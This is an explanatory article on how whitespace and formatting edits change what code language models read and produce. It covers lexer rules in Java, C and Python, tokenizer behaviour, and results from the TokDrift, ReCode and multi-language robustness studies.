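# How formatting changes affect code models and the feature attributions that explain them

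## What counts as a formatting change, and how code models are used

Programmers use language models trained on source code, often called code models, to complete functions, repair bugs, translate programs between languages and flag code that may be insecure. A program reaches such a model as plain text, so the model receives the indentation, spaces and line breaks along with the instructions. A compiler throws most of that layout away. Here is a short Java function that returns `x`, or `max` if `x` is larger:

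```java
static int clamp(int x, int max) {
    if (x > max) {
        return max;
    }
    return x;
}
```

And here it is without any optional space or line break:

```java
static int clamp(int x,int max){if(x>max){return max;}return x;}
```

A Java compiler reads the same 26 units in both versions and builds the same function from them. A correct Python translation of one version is therefore correct for both, and any security flaw is present in both. A model's answers to questions about what the function does should stay the same when the layout changes. One might also expect an explanation tool to report the same reasons for those answers.

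The 26 units are lexical tokens, which are the keywords, names, operators, numbers and punctuation marks of the language's grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), a study of how small rewrites affect nine code models, gives the example of `x+1`, which is always a name, an operator and a number, however many spaces surround the plus sign. Language models instead split text into subword tokens, which a space can change. A formatting edit is a change to indentation, spacing, line breaks or blank lines that leaves the program's lexical tokens and behaviour unchanged.

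A program can check the token half of that definition by running the language's lexer, the part of a compiler that splits text into tokens, on both versions and comparing the results. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a similar check in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*. They used each language's lexer and grammar to work out which indents, spaces and newlines could be removed from a program, and required the syntax tree, the parser's representation of the program's structure, to stay identical. Comparing trees is slightly looser than comparing tokens, because removing a pair of redundant parentheses changes the tokens but can leave the tree the same.

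### Java and C: mostly free whitespace

Under Oracle's Java language specification, the compiler sorts a program's characters into white space, comments and tokens, then discards everything except the tokens. Space matters only where two tokens would otherwise run together, as when the two keywords in `static void` become the single name `staticvoid`. Models sometimes remove a space that is needed. When Pan and colleagues asked Gemini-1.5 for code without spacing, it produced `staticboolHasCloseElements`, which no longer declares a method.

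*The C Preprocessor*, the GNU manual by Stallman and Weinberg (2025), explains that whitespace in C also separates tokens but is not itself a token. Removing whitespace can fuse operators and numbers as easily as words, because the C preprocessor always takes the longest token it can. It reads `a+++++b` as `a ++ ++ + b`, which is not valid C, although `a++ + ++b` is. It reads `0xE+12` as one malformed number, although `0xE + 12` is an ordinary sum. A script that strips or inserts spaces by simple pattern matching will eventually hit such a case, so it is worth checking its output with a lexer.

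### Python: indentation with a free choice of width

In Python, indentation marks which statements belong together. Under the rules in the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis*, the lexer keeps a stack of indentation levels. A line that starts further right than the one before it opens a block and produces an INDENT token; a line that returns to an earlier level produces a DEDENT token for each block it closes. Consider:

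```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        s += x
    return s
```

`total([2, 3])` returns 5. Indenting the last line by four more spaces puts it inside the loop, so the function returns 2. This edit changes only whitespace, but it is not a formatting change because it moves a DEDENT token and changes the result.

The width of each indentation step doesn't change what a Python program means. Two spaces, four spaces or one tab per level all give the same INDENT and DEDENT tokens, and the Python documentation includes a working function whose nested blocks are indented by inconsistent amounts. Four spaces is a convention. TU Delft's *PEP 8 style guidelines*, a textbook summary of Python's official style guide, recommends it to students and recommends spaces over tabs. Python also ignores blank lines, and inside brackets it ignores line breaks and indentation.

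Pan and colleagues could remove indentation, newlines and spaces from Java, C++ and C#, but only spaces from Python. "Removing the formatting" is therefore a much milder edit in Python than in Java.

### Where whitespace matters after all

Mixing tabs and spaces in a Python file is the best-known problem. If one line of a block starts with eight spaces and the next with a single tab, their indentation matches only if a tab counts as eight spaces, so Python raises a `TabError`. Converting a random selection of lines from spaces to tabs may therefore break the program, but converting every indent in the file is safe.

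String literals are data, so an extra space inside quotation marks changes what the program prints or compares. This is easy to overlook in multi-line strings, because an indentation tool may shift their contents along with the surrounding code. In a triple-quoted Python string, every space and line break counts. In a Java text block, the compiler strips the indentation that all lines share and keeps the rest, so shifting the whole block, including the closing quotation marks, is harmless, but shifting one line may change the string. Spaces can also matter inside the braces of a Python f-string, which inserts values into text. `f"{x = }"` includes the expression along with its value and keeps the spaces around the equals sign, so `f"{x=}"` produces different text.

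In C and C++ the preprocessor, which rewrites the source before compilation proper, adds exceptions of its own:

- Its commands are lines that begin with `#`, as *The preprocessing language*, a section of the GNU manual, sets out. Joining such a line to its neighbour breaks the command.
- In `#define ADD(A, B)` a space before the opening parenthesis changes the kind of macro that the line defines. The programming notes *Preprocessor features* describe the effect: the parenthesis and everything after it become replacement text.
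- A macro can turn its argument into a string. Under the C rule in Shape of Code's *The # operator*, any whitespace between the argument's tokens becomes one space in that string, and the draft C++ standard from WG21, the language's standards committee, has the same rule. `a+b` and `a + b` then yield different strings, though two spaces in place of one make no difference.

The last case is why the definition asks for unchanged behaviour as well as unchanged tokens.

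Joining two lines can also change a program if the first contains a comment. In Java, a comment that begins with `//` runs to the end of the line, so code joined from the next line becomes part of the comment. Adding a blank line matters less, though it may shift the line numbers in the program's error reports. Studies of formatting generally disregard this, which seems reasonable unless the program uses its own line numbers.

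### Renaming, comments and rewritten loops

Many other edits preserve a program's behaviour but are not formatting changes. Renaming a variable replaces a token and adds or removes information, since `password_length` is more informative than `v1`. Turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop replaces many tokens. Comment changes are a borderline case, because a Java compiler discards comments just as it discards spaces. They fall outside the definition because comments contain ordinary language that a model can use. For example, deleting "caller must check the length" removes a clue about security.

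Studies often group these edits together. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is an early benchmark that does this, with over 30 transformations of the prompts given to code-generating models. The table sorts its edits, and those of the two 2025 studies, by the definition used here.

| Study | Edit | Formatting edit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, "code format" | Insert empty lines | Yes |
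| | Swap tabs and spaces in indentation | Yes, if the result stays consistent |
| | Split the longest line in two | Yes, if the split is a legal continuation |
| | Turn docstrings into comments | No: a string token disappears |
| Wang and colleagues, "docstrings" | Add or drop spaces in the description | No: the spaces are inside a string |
| Wang and colleagues, "code syntax" | Swap loop types, insert dead code, swap operands, rename variables | No |
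| Li and colleagues, spacing rules | Insert a space next to an operator or bracket | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, naming rules | Change `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst` and similar | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Remove optional indentation, spaces and newlines | Yes |

A docstring (fourth row) is the string at the top of a Python function that describes the function. Python keeps docstrings in the running program but discards comments, so even the benchmark's "format" category is not purely formatting.

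Pooling matters because the kinds of edit differ in strength. Wang and colleagues found their models most sensitive to syntax edits, so an average over all four of their categories would be weak evidence about layout. The same caution applies to the headline figure in *TokDrift*, whose conclusion groups "whitespace edits or identifier renamings" together as minor formatting changes. Its introduction reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the most accurate model in the study, changed its result on 6.09% of altered inputs. The separate figures are 5.71% for spacing and 8.27% for naming, and only the first is evidence about formatting. The pooled figure is close to the spacing figure here, and Li and colleagues report the two kinds separately, but when a study gives only the pooled number, readers cannot tell how much of it is due to layout.

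### Generating and classifying

Code models do two broad kinds of work. The first is generation, in which the model writes something new. Pan and colleagues gave models a program with its middle missing and asked for the missing part, the task behind most autocomplete tools. Li and colleagues tested bug fixing, translation between Java and Python, and summarization in plain English. Researchers usually judge generated code by running it against tests. To judge the summaries, Li and colleagues had the same model write code from each summary alone, then tested that code.

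In classification, the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. For example, it may decide whether a function contains a vulnerability, whether two fragments are clones, or which of several programmers wrote a file (authorship identification). Most classifiers also attach a probability to the label, so a formatting edit can lower that probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label. Similarly, in code generation, two outputs can differ in nearly every line and both pass the tests.

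The basic measure of instability for either use is the flip rate, the share of edited inputs on which the predicted label, or the correctness of the output, changes in either direction. It counts changes that cancel out in accuracy. Suppose an edit alters 80 of a study's 100 programs, and the model goes from right to wrong on four of them and from wrong to right on another four. Accuracy is unchanged, but the flip rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

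The "sensitivity" score in *TokDrift* is a flip rate in this sense, calculated over only the altered inputs. Wang and colleagues also count changes in both directions in their Robust Relative metric, but they divide by the whole dataset, so the same eight flips would give 8%. They also make several randomly edited copies of each prompt and count a change if any copy produces it. If each copy had an independent 5% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one flip in five copies would be about 23%. Figures from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same edit.

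Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. A flip rate shows that predictions depend on layout but does not provide this breakdown. For example, if a classifier rates a C function 90% likely to be vulnerable, an attribution method might give a large positive score to a call to `strcpy`, which copies text without checking its length, and scores near zero to most other tokens. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate such scores by altering parts of the input and recording how the prediction changes. A high score for `strcpy` means that the prediction relied on that call, whether or not the call is dangerous in that place. A classifier may also give two layouts of the same function the same label while the attribution assigns high scores to different lines.

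### When layout is fair evidence

Some tasks depend partly on layout. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) start from the observation that every programmer has a characteristic style, and they treat formatting as one of the choices that a language's grammar leaves open. Where a programmer puts braces and spaces can therefore help to identify the author, and an authorship model that ignored formatting would lose useful information. However, Allamanis and colleagues also found that roughly a third of code reviews contain comments about following conventions, so layout in a shared codebase may reflect the team more than the individual, and an automatic formatter can erase these clues. Their own tool suggests formatting that fits a project's habits, so it must take layout into account. An autocomplete model should also continue using tabs when the file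 uses tabs, though whether its code works should not depend on that.

Vulnerability detection is different because whether a program is vulnerable depends on what it does when it runs. Formatting edits don't change that, so a detector that labels one layout safe and the other vulnerable is wrong about one of them. A prediction or attribution that depends on layout when layout is irrelevant to the task is a formatting artefact. Relying on layout can still raise a detector's test score. For example, if the vulnerable examples in a dataset happen to come from projects that indent with tabs, tabs will predict the label in that dataset until someone reformats the code.

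The hardest case for this division is a bug in Apple's handling of SSL certificates, which Allamanis and colleagues cite as an example of how formatting can affect reliability. A duplicated `goto fail;` below an `if` statement was indented as if the condition controlled it. Because there were no braces around the two lines, the second one ran every time and skipped a security check. A human reviewer could use the mismatch between indentation and structure as a clue to what the programmer had intended, but the flaw itself was in the tokens. A formatter would have corrected the indentation without fixing the flaw, and a detector that relied on the indentation could then have missed it.

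## How a whitespace edit changes what the model reads

A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into a sequence of whole numbers, and the language model computes its answer from those numbers alone. A formatting edit can therefore affect the answer only if it changes the sequence. Whether it does depends on the tokenizer and on any cleaning of the text beforehand.

### From characters to embeddings

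Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, compare 14 existing tokenizers and describe the steps that most of them share:

1. Some tokenizers normalize the text, for example by replacing every run of whitespace with one space.
2. Pre-tokenization cuts the text into chunks by fixed rules, usually at whitespace and often where letters, digits and punctuation meet. In most tokenizers, no later step joins characters from different chunks.
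3. Inside each chunk, the tokenizer builds subword tokens. Nine of the 14 use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pairs according to a learned list of merges.
4. Each subword token has a number, its ID. The model uses the ID to look up an embedding, a list of learned values that represents the token in all later calculations.

The training program builds the list of merges by counting pairs of symbols, without using the grammar of any programming language. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. If two adjacent spaces are the most frequent pair, the first merge produces a two-space token, and a later merge may join two of those into a four-space token.

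Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes how vocabularies therefore hold the same word twice, with and without the leading space, under different IDs. In the lookup step, `return` and `␣return` (where ␣ marks a space) are as distinct as `return` and `while`. Any similarity between the embeddings of `return` and `␣return` has to come from training.

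In the main example in *TokDrift*, a program contains the text `.factorial`, which the tokenizer turns into `.factor` and `ial`. Since merges stay within a chunk, the pre-tokenizer must have kept the dot and the name together. With a space after the dot, it splits the text before the space, giving `.` and `␣factorial`. The two versions share no subword tokens, though a compiler reads both as a dot and a name. Li and colleagues asked a model to translate the program into another programming language. Given the original, the model named its factorial function `comb` and later referred to it as `combin`, so the translation failed. Given the version with the extra space, it translated the program correctly, perhaps because `factorial` was now in a single token.

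Subword tokens often straddle the boundaries of lexical tokens in this way. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports on 200 code snippets in each of six programming languages. At least half of the syntactic boundaries fell inside a subword token with every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, where 16.98% did. Code is full of adjacent punctuation marks, and most pre-tokenizers allow them to merge, so `):` can be one token. Adding a space before the colon splits it into two.

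### Indentation, tabs and newlines

GPT-2's tokenizer, from 2019, encodes each whitespace character separately, except that the last space before a word joins the word. Eight spaces followed by `return` become seven single-space tokens and `␣return`. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe building Codex, an early OpenAI code model, from GPT-3. Whitespace was the largest source of inefficiency when GPT-3's tokenizer encoded code, so they added tokens for runs of spaces of different lengths, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

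Later tokenizers also have whitespace tokens. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizers of Llama-3.2, Qwen-3 and GPT-4o learn theirs from data, while those of Phi-3 and Gemma-2 have a predefined set. A learned set can lack tokens for some lengths. The tokenizer of *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish text model, learned 11 tokens for runs of 3 to 16 spaces, so at least three of those 14 lengths need more than one token.

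The effect of reindenting code therefore depends on the model's tokenizer. Changing the indent from four spaces to two gives GPT-2 fewer space tokens, so all later tokens move to earlier positions. A tokenizer that has single tokens for runs of spaces produces about as many tokens as before, but some have different IDs. In GPT-2, replacing the spaces with a tab also changes the token for the first word of the line, for example from `␣return` to `return`, because there is no longer a space to join the word.

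Tokens that stand for a run of whitespace should save more in deeply nested code than in code with little indentation. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) compares encodings of one short Python snippet, which takes 52 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, 57 with Llama's and 40 with GPT-4's. Only one line is indented, so indentation can explain only a few of the 12 tokens that GPT-4's tokenizer saves over GPT-2's.

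Even with run tokens, layout is still a large part of what a code model processes. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) reports that whitespace makes up 13% to 18% of the tokens that models have to predict in code, depending on the tokenizer, and about 3% in Wikipedia text. The whitespace tokens in code are mostly newlines and indentation, while those in ordinary prose are plain spaces.

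Newlines can also merge with what follows them. StarCoder's tokenizer often combines a newline and the next line's indentation into one token, as *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) explains. A prompt that ends in a newline therefore stops partway through what would normally be a single token. On the JavaScript tasks of the MBXP benchmark, StarCoder scored 27.2% with ordinary generation and 44.0% with token alignment, a method that lets the model regenerate the last characters of the prompt as part of a longer token. The newline at the end of the prompt caused most of that difference.

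### Longer layouts and input limits

Every model accepts a limited number of tokens, and many pipelines cut off any input beyond that limit. CodeBERT, a model that researchers often use to classify code, accepts at most 512 tokens, according to *code intelligence*, a guide from the open-source machine-learning toolkit Ludwig. Defects often appear in the middle or at the end of a function, according to the guide, so a detector can miss them if the end is cut off.

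Changing a 60-line function's indentation from two spaces per level to four adds 240 spaces if its lines are on average two levels deep. A tokenizer like GPT-2's turns those into 240 more tokens, nearly half of CodeBERT's limit, but a tokenizer with single tokens for runs of spaces of each length may add none. The 240 extra tokens can push the vulnerable line out of the input, and a changed prediction would then reflect missing code.

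Pan and colleagues removed optional layout from a sample of 100,000 files per language and counted the tokens before and after with GPT-4o's tokenizer. The count fell by 14.7% for Java, 13.2% for both C# and C++, and 4.0% for Python, where most of the layout has to stay. One small Java class went from 60 tokens to 47. At the Java average, a function of 590 tokens would shrink to about 503 and fit within a 512-token limit. A single function rarely exceeds the limit of a model that accepts long inputs, but a whole repository may.

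### Preprocessing that removes layout

Some formatting edits never reach the model. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM, two multilingual text models, replace each run of spaces, tabs and newlines with a single space. Reindenting a program therefore doesn't change the input to these models, even when it changes what the program does. The two versions of the Python function `total` from the previous section, with `return s` after the loop or inside it, both become `def total(xs): s = 0 for x in xs: s += x return s`, so a model would receive the same text for both. *MoganBert-TR* gives the same reason for preserving indentation. In a test on 540 code files in 18 languages, decoding the tokens restored the original text for 100% of files with its tokenizer and 0% with that of BERTurk, another Turkish model.

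Current general-purpose models do not normalize whitespace like this. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that space, tab and newline are distinct vocabulary items in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in open-weight models. It tested this with Whitespace, a programming language written entirely in those three characters. The tokenizers reproduced a known correct program byte for byte, although none of the models could write a valid one.

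A training script can also remove layout before the tokenizer runs. One line of Python is enough:

```python
code = " ".join(code.split())
```

This normalization replaces every run of whitespace with one space, including runs inside string literals, so differences in indentation width, tabs and blank lines disappear. If an edit adds a space where there was none, that space remains, so `x+1` and `x + 1` still differ. Moving the brace in `) {` to its own line therefore has no effect, but the same move in `){` adds a space.

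Anyone testing formatting edits on an existing benchmark should first check whether the script that loads the data collapses whitespace. For example, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2021) include defect detection on Devign, a dataset of C functions, in their CodeXGLUE collection. If the loading script collapses whitespace, reindenting the functions cannot change any prediction, so we can't learn anything about the model from a flip rate of zero. Otherwise, the tokenizer receives the full edit.

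Another approach splits the code into lexical tokens before learning any merges. Chirkova and Troshin's *CodeBPE* (2023) replaces the raw layout with markers such as `NEW_LINE` and `INDENT`. This preserves Python's block structure but discards indentation width and optional spaces, so grammar-aware tokenizers are also a possible remedy for sensitivity to formatting.

Formatting edits change neither a program's syntax tree nor its control-flow graph, which records the order in which the program's instructions can run. A model that reads only these structures therefore receives the same input after the edit. *Convolutional Neural Networks over Control Flow Graphs for Software Defect Prediction* (2018) presents a defect predictor that reads control-flow graphs instead of syntax trees, because two programs that do the same thing can have quite different trees, for instance when one declares and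 assigns a variable in a single statement and the other uses two. If a model receives the program's text alongside the tree, formatting edits still change its input.

| What the model receives | Does a change in indentation width, tabs or blank lines reach it? | Does a new space, as in `x + 1`, reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens, whitespace kept | Yes | Yes |
| Subword tokens after the one-line script above | No | Yes |
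| mBERT's tokens, which also split at punctuation | No | No |
| Lexical tokens with line and indent markers | No | No |
| Syntax tree or control-flow graph only | No | No |

### TokDrift's tests of added spaces

Li and colleagues measured what happens when layout does reach the model. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, each in three sizes. Their eight benchmarks contain 1,546 inputs: 328 for bug fixing, 328 for summarization and 890 for translation between Java and Python. Before making the edits, they repaired faulty tests and gave the Java programs standard Java naming so that the edits would not accidentally break anything.

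The study has 18 spacing rules and six renaming rules. Each spacing rule inserts one space between a particular pair of neighbouring lexical tokens, such as `)` and `;`, wherever that pair occurs. Li and colleagues chose the ten most frequent pairs for each language, with some overlap between languages, and added two broad rules that insert spaces at many kinds of boundary. They applied one rule at a time, and the spacing rules produced 12,804 altered inputs per model.

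None of these rules changes indentation, swaps tabs for spaces, breaks a line or removes a space, so the results don't show the effect of reindenting. The tab and blank-line edits in Wang and colleagues' *ReCode* come closer to that. Many of the edits here also produce code that people rarely write, such as `( )` for an empty argument list, and a standard formatter would make milder changes.

The models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. An unchanged input should then give the same output every time, so a flip in correctness comes from the edit, not from random sampling. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one the model picks and alter the rest of the output. The flip rate counts such a case the same as a serious misreading of the program.

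Averaged over models and rules, the spacing edits flipped the correctness of 8.29% of the altered inputs, compared with 9.26% for renaming. The averages for spacing alone differ by model:

| Series | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 10.22% | 10.99% | 8.51% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | 7.07% | 8.87% | 5.71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B, 6.7B, 33B) | 8.36% | 8.71% | 6.26% |

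The largest model in each series is the most stable, by a statistically significant margin. But the medium model has the highest flip rate in every series, so stability does not rise steadily with size. One possible reason is that a weak model fails many tasks under either layout, so it has fewer correct answers that could become wrong. Llama-3 3B, for example, solved only 32% of the Java tasks before the layout changed. Flip rates depend partly on how many tasks are borderline for a model, so they are hard to use for comparing models of very different strength.

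Accuracy changed by less than the flip rates because gains and losses partly cancelled out. The largest drop was for Llama-3 8B on Java under the broadest spacing rule, from 43.15% to 34.88%, or about 64 fewer solved tasks out of 774. Under the same rule, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B lost 0.13 points and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B gained 0.52. The average loss over the nine models was 2.90 points, and no other spacing rule lowered the Java average by more than 1.7 points. Adding a space after the dot, as in the `.factorial` example, lowered Llama-3 8B's Java accuracy by 6.33 points but raised DeepSeek-Coder-33B's by 2.07.

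### Why the outputs change

Each comparison differs only in the edit, so the study gives good evidence that added spaces cause some outputs to flip. It is less clear which property of the edited text causes the flips. Li and colleagues offer three analyses, all correlational.

They first suggest that models do worse on patterns that were rare in their training data. Using GitHub search as a stand-in for that data, they counted how often each pattern occurs with and without the space. They could do this for only some of the rules. The spaced version was always rarer, which fits the idea that all the edits are somewhat unfamiliar. If rarity were the main cause, however, the rarest patterns should also do the most damage. Setting the Java counts beside the average accuracy changes shows no such trend:

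| Edit (Java) | Frequency relative to the original pattern | Average change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| `).` to `) .` | 0.06% | −0.16 |
| `()` to `( )` | 0.14% | −1.09 |
| `);` to `) ;` | 0.57% | −0.07 |
| `++)` to `++ )` | 2.90% | +0.16 |
| `))` to `) )` | 3.33% | −0.30 |
| `(name` to `( name` | 3.84% | −0.36 |
| `.name` to `. name` | 16.22% | −1.15 |
| `.*` to `. *` | 21.35% | −0.37 |

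Rarity alone does not predict how much damage an edit does, since the most harmful edit in the table is one of the least rare. This comparison is rough because the rules affect different numbers of inputs, and some changed predictions cancel out in the accuracy figure. The count for `. name` may also include comments, where a full stop followed by a space and a word is ordinary English.

In their second analysis, Li and colleagues checked whether an edit changed how the tokenizer divides any identifier, as when `factor` and `ial` become `factorial`. Inputs with at least one such change flipped more often in all nine models. For the large models, the spacing flip rates with and without such a change were 11.89% and 7.24% for Llama-3, 7.37% and 5.09% for Qwen2.5-Coder, and 7.12% and 5.80% for DeepSeek-Coder. This fits the view that broken-up names are harder for a model to use. However, inputs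 with such a change have probably also undergone more edits overall, because longer programs contain more names and the broad rules edit more places. Inputs whose names stayed intact still flipped at rates of 5% or more, so changes in how names are divided cannot be the whole explanation.

In their third analysis, Li and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token. For the last token in each edited stretch, they computed the cosine similarity between the hidden states in the two versions, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity was almost 0 at the first layer, rose in the middle layers and dropped again at the last. They conclude that the problem originates in the early embeddings.

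Similarity almost inevitably starts low, since different tokens have different embeddings. The rise is more informative because it suggests that the model largely treats the two versions as equivalent. For two rules, `()` to `( )` and `).` to `) .`, similarity stayed low in the middle layers too. The first had one of the highest flip rates, but the second barely changed average accuracy. The study did not include a causal test, which would replace the hidden states of the edited version with those of the original and check whether the original answer returned.

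Its own counts also show that tokenization cannot explain everything. The Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder tokenizers changed how they split names in the same number of altered inputs, 3,489 of 12,804, and the types of change match almost exactly. Yet Llama-3 had the higher flip rate at every size. Much of that gap must come from something else, such as the amount of code in the training data.

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, each with a different tokenizer. They then altered the spelling, spacing and styling of simple multiple-choice questions. The average relative loss in accuracy ranged from 17% to 27%, and models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer had similar losses. The most robust tokenizer, TokenMonster, treats a word with and without a leading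 space as the same token, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it more robust. These results are direct evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects robustness for ordinary language. The benchmark excludes code because models of this size performed inconsistently on it.

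## What formatting edits do to generated code

Everyday reformatting mostly changes indentation and line breaks, which the edits in *TokDrift* did not touch. Wang and colleagues tested such changes in 2022 with the ReCode benchmark. The models they tested are now old, but the benchmark is still informative because it gives results for each edit separately and counts answers that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right.

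### ReCode's tests and metrics

The formatting tests use HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with unit tests, and MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks. For each problem, Wang and colleagues gave the model the function's description and the first half of a correct solution, and asked it to write the rest. They then changed the prompt's layout and tested the finished function again. Apart from the docstring conversion, which is not purely formatting, their format edits swap tabs and spaces in the indentation, split the longest line, or add blank lines (after the description, at the end of the prompt, or at random positions). They made five versions of each problem for the random blank lines and one for each of the other edits.

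They ran nine models with greedy decoding: six versions of CodeGen with 2 to 16 billion parameters, two of InCoder, and GPT-J.

The benchmark has three metrics. With *s* edited versions of each problem and one answer per version, they are:

```
Robust Pass     = problems solved on all s versions / all problems

Robust Drop     = (original accuracy - Robust Pass) / original accuracy

Robust Relative = (right-to-wrong + wrong-to-right changes) / all problems
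```

Robust Pass is a worst-case score, so a model that solves only four of a problem's five versions gets no credit for that problem. Robust Relative likewise counts a change if any version produces one.

When a model generates *n* answers to each prompt and gets *k* attempts at a problem, Robust Pass becomes the average over all problems of

```
1 - C(n - r, k) / C(n, k)
```

`C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and the model solved every edited version in *r* of the *n* rounds. The fraction is the probability that *k* rounds picked at random include none of those *r*. With one answer and one attempt, the formula reduces to the share above.

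Robust Drop can make weak models look especially fragile because it divides the loss in accuracy by the original accuracy. InCoder-1B, the smallest model, solved 31 of the 164 HumanEval problems with the original indentation and 24 with tabs. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points, from 0.189 to 0.146, which is a Robust Drop of 22.6%. The same loss of seven problems would give CodeGen-16B-mono, which solved 90, a Robust Drop of 7.8%.

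### Tabs, split lines and blank lines in Python

Tabs did not hurt every model. CodeGen-16B-mono's HumanEval score rose from 0.549 to 0.561, or from 90 solved problems to 92. InCoder-6B lost 2.4 points on HumanEval but gained 3.3 on MBPP, so the direction of the effect depends on the benchmark.

The table converts the HumanEval rates into numbers of problems, added up over the nine models, to show what happened to individual answers. Of the models' 1,476 answers, 538 were correct before any edit.

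| Edit | Solved after the edit | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces to tabs | 531 | 49 | 42 |
| Longest line split | 520 | 39 | 21 |
| Blank line after the description | 526 | 31 | 19 |
| Blank line at the end of the prompt | 489 | 79 | 30 |

Tabs changed 91 answers, but the number of correct answers fell by only seven. A blank line at the end of the prompt changed slightly more answers, and the number correct fell much further because more than twice as many answers became wrong as became right. The blank line also did more harm on MBPP, where it lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points, while tabs raised it by 0.5.

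The position of the blank line evidently matters. The models solved a net 12 fewer problems when it came after the description, and 49 fewer when it came at the end of the prompt. The model continues writing from the end of the prompt, so a newline there can cut a token short, as with StarCoder in the previous section. A blank line may also suggest that a block of code is complete.

Wang and colleagues print one failure that fits the second explanation. The function should square the list entries at positions divisible by 3, cube those at other positions divisible by 4, leave the rest unchanged and return the sum. The prompt stopped after the line that does the squaring. CodeGen-16B-mono completed the function correctly from the original prompt. With a blank line added at the end, it wrote the branch for cubes but left out the one for all other entries. For the list `[1, 2, 3]`, the new function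 returns 1 instead of 6.

Some of the losses under tabs may come from mixed indentation. If the prompt uses tabs and the model continues with spaces, Python can reject the whole function even if its logic is right. A unit test records the same failure as it would for wrong logic. The gains are harder to explain this way, since the original prompts were already consistently indented.

Random blank lines produced the largest drops in accuracy, but this edit was tested on five versions of each answer and the others on one. The nine models solved only 415 HumanEval problems on all five versions, and average accuracy fell by 8.3 points on HumanEval and 11.5 points on MBPP. Because failing any one of the five versions counted as a failure, these figures do not show that random blank lines are more harmful than a blank line at the end.

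The benchmark's overall "format" score is stricter still, counting a problem as solved only if the model succeeds under every format edit, including one that turns the description from a docstring into comments. Each problem has ten prompts, five with random blank lines and one for each of the other edits. CodeGen-16B-mono scores 0.354 by this rule, although no single edit lowers its score below 0.457. The effect of running a formatter once should be closer to the single-edit results.

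### Java, C++ and JavaScript

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) adapted the ReCode benchmark to Java, C++ and JavaScript, leaving out Python because ReCode already covers it. They used translated versions of the 164 HumanEval problems and raised the average number of tests per problem from about seven to more than 700, which exposes solutions that fail only on unusual inputs. They tested four older models from the CodeGen and InCoder families and two newer ones, Magicoder-7B and a Qwen coding model of similar size.

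The next table gives the percentage of problems that the two newer models solved. For the edited prompts, a problem counts only if the model solved it in all five runs. The table leaves out the edit that rewrites description comments.

| Edit | Magicoder: Java | C++ | JavaScript | Qwen: Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 61 | 74 | 77 | 63 | 68 |
| Spaces to tabs | 81 | 48 | 71 | 73 | 49 | 57 |
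| Longest line split | 77 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| Blank line at a random position | 77 | 52 | 68 | 80 | 50 | 51 |
| Blank line after the description | 81 | 51 | 71 | 68 | 52 | 57 |
| Blank line at the end of the prompt | 76 | 52 | 62 | 77 | 54 | 45 |

Tabs cannot cause indentation errors in these three languages, but the C++ scores are 13 to 14 points lower with the tab edit than without it.

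Averaged over the five edits, Magicoder's relative loss is 9% in Java, 17% in C++ and 11% in JavaScript. The Qwen model's losses are 4%, 19% and 24%. Rabbi and colleagues conclude from all their edits together that Java is the most robust language and C++ the most fragile. With layout edits alone, Java is also the most robust language for these two models, but Qwen's largest loss is in JavaScript.

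Other kinds of edit did more damage. Magicoder's relative losses were 32% to 41% for changes to the description, 26% to 34% for syntax edits and 19% to 24% for changes to the function's name. The Qwen model's losses, in the same order, were 34% to 52%, 29% to 43% and 20% to 45%. These figures are averages over the edits in each category. ReCode's category scores require success under all the edits, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

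It is unclear how much of the loss in the table comes from the edits. Rabbi and colleagues describe their decoding as greedy, but they also report a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model choose some tokens at random. With such sampling, requiring five successes lowers the score even when the prompt stays the same. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 59% chance of solving it five times in a row, compared with a 99% chance of solving it at least three times out of five.

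The scores suggest that the models sampled their outputs instead of decoding greedily. Rabbi and colleagues also give results for a looser rule that requires three successes out of five. Under greedy decoding, five copies of the same prompt would give the same answer, so the choice of rule would matter only for edits with a random element, and at most two of the six format edits have one. Yet Magicoder's average C++ score over all six rises from 51% to 62% under the looser rule. For two edits to account for that rise, their scores would have to average about 84%, far above the 61% that Magicoder reached without any edit.

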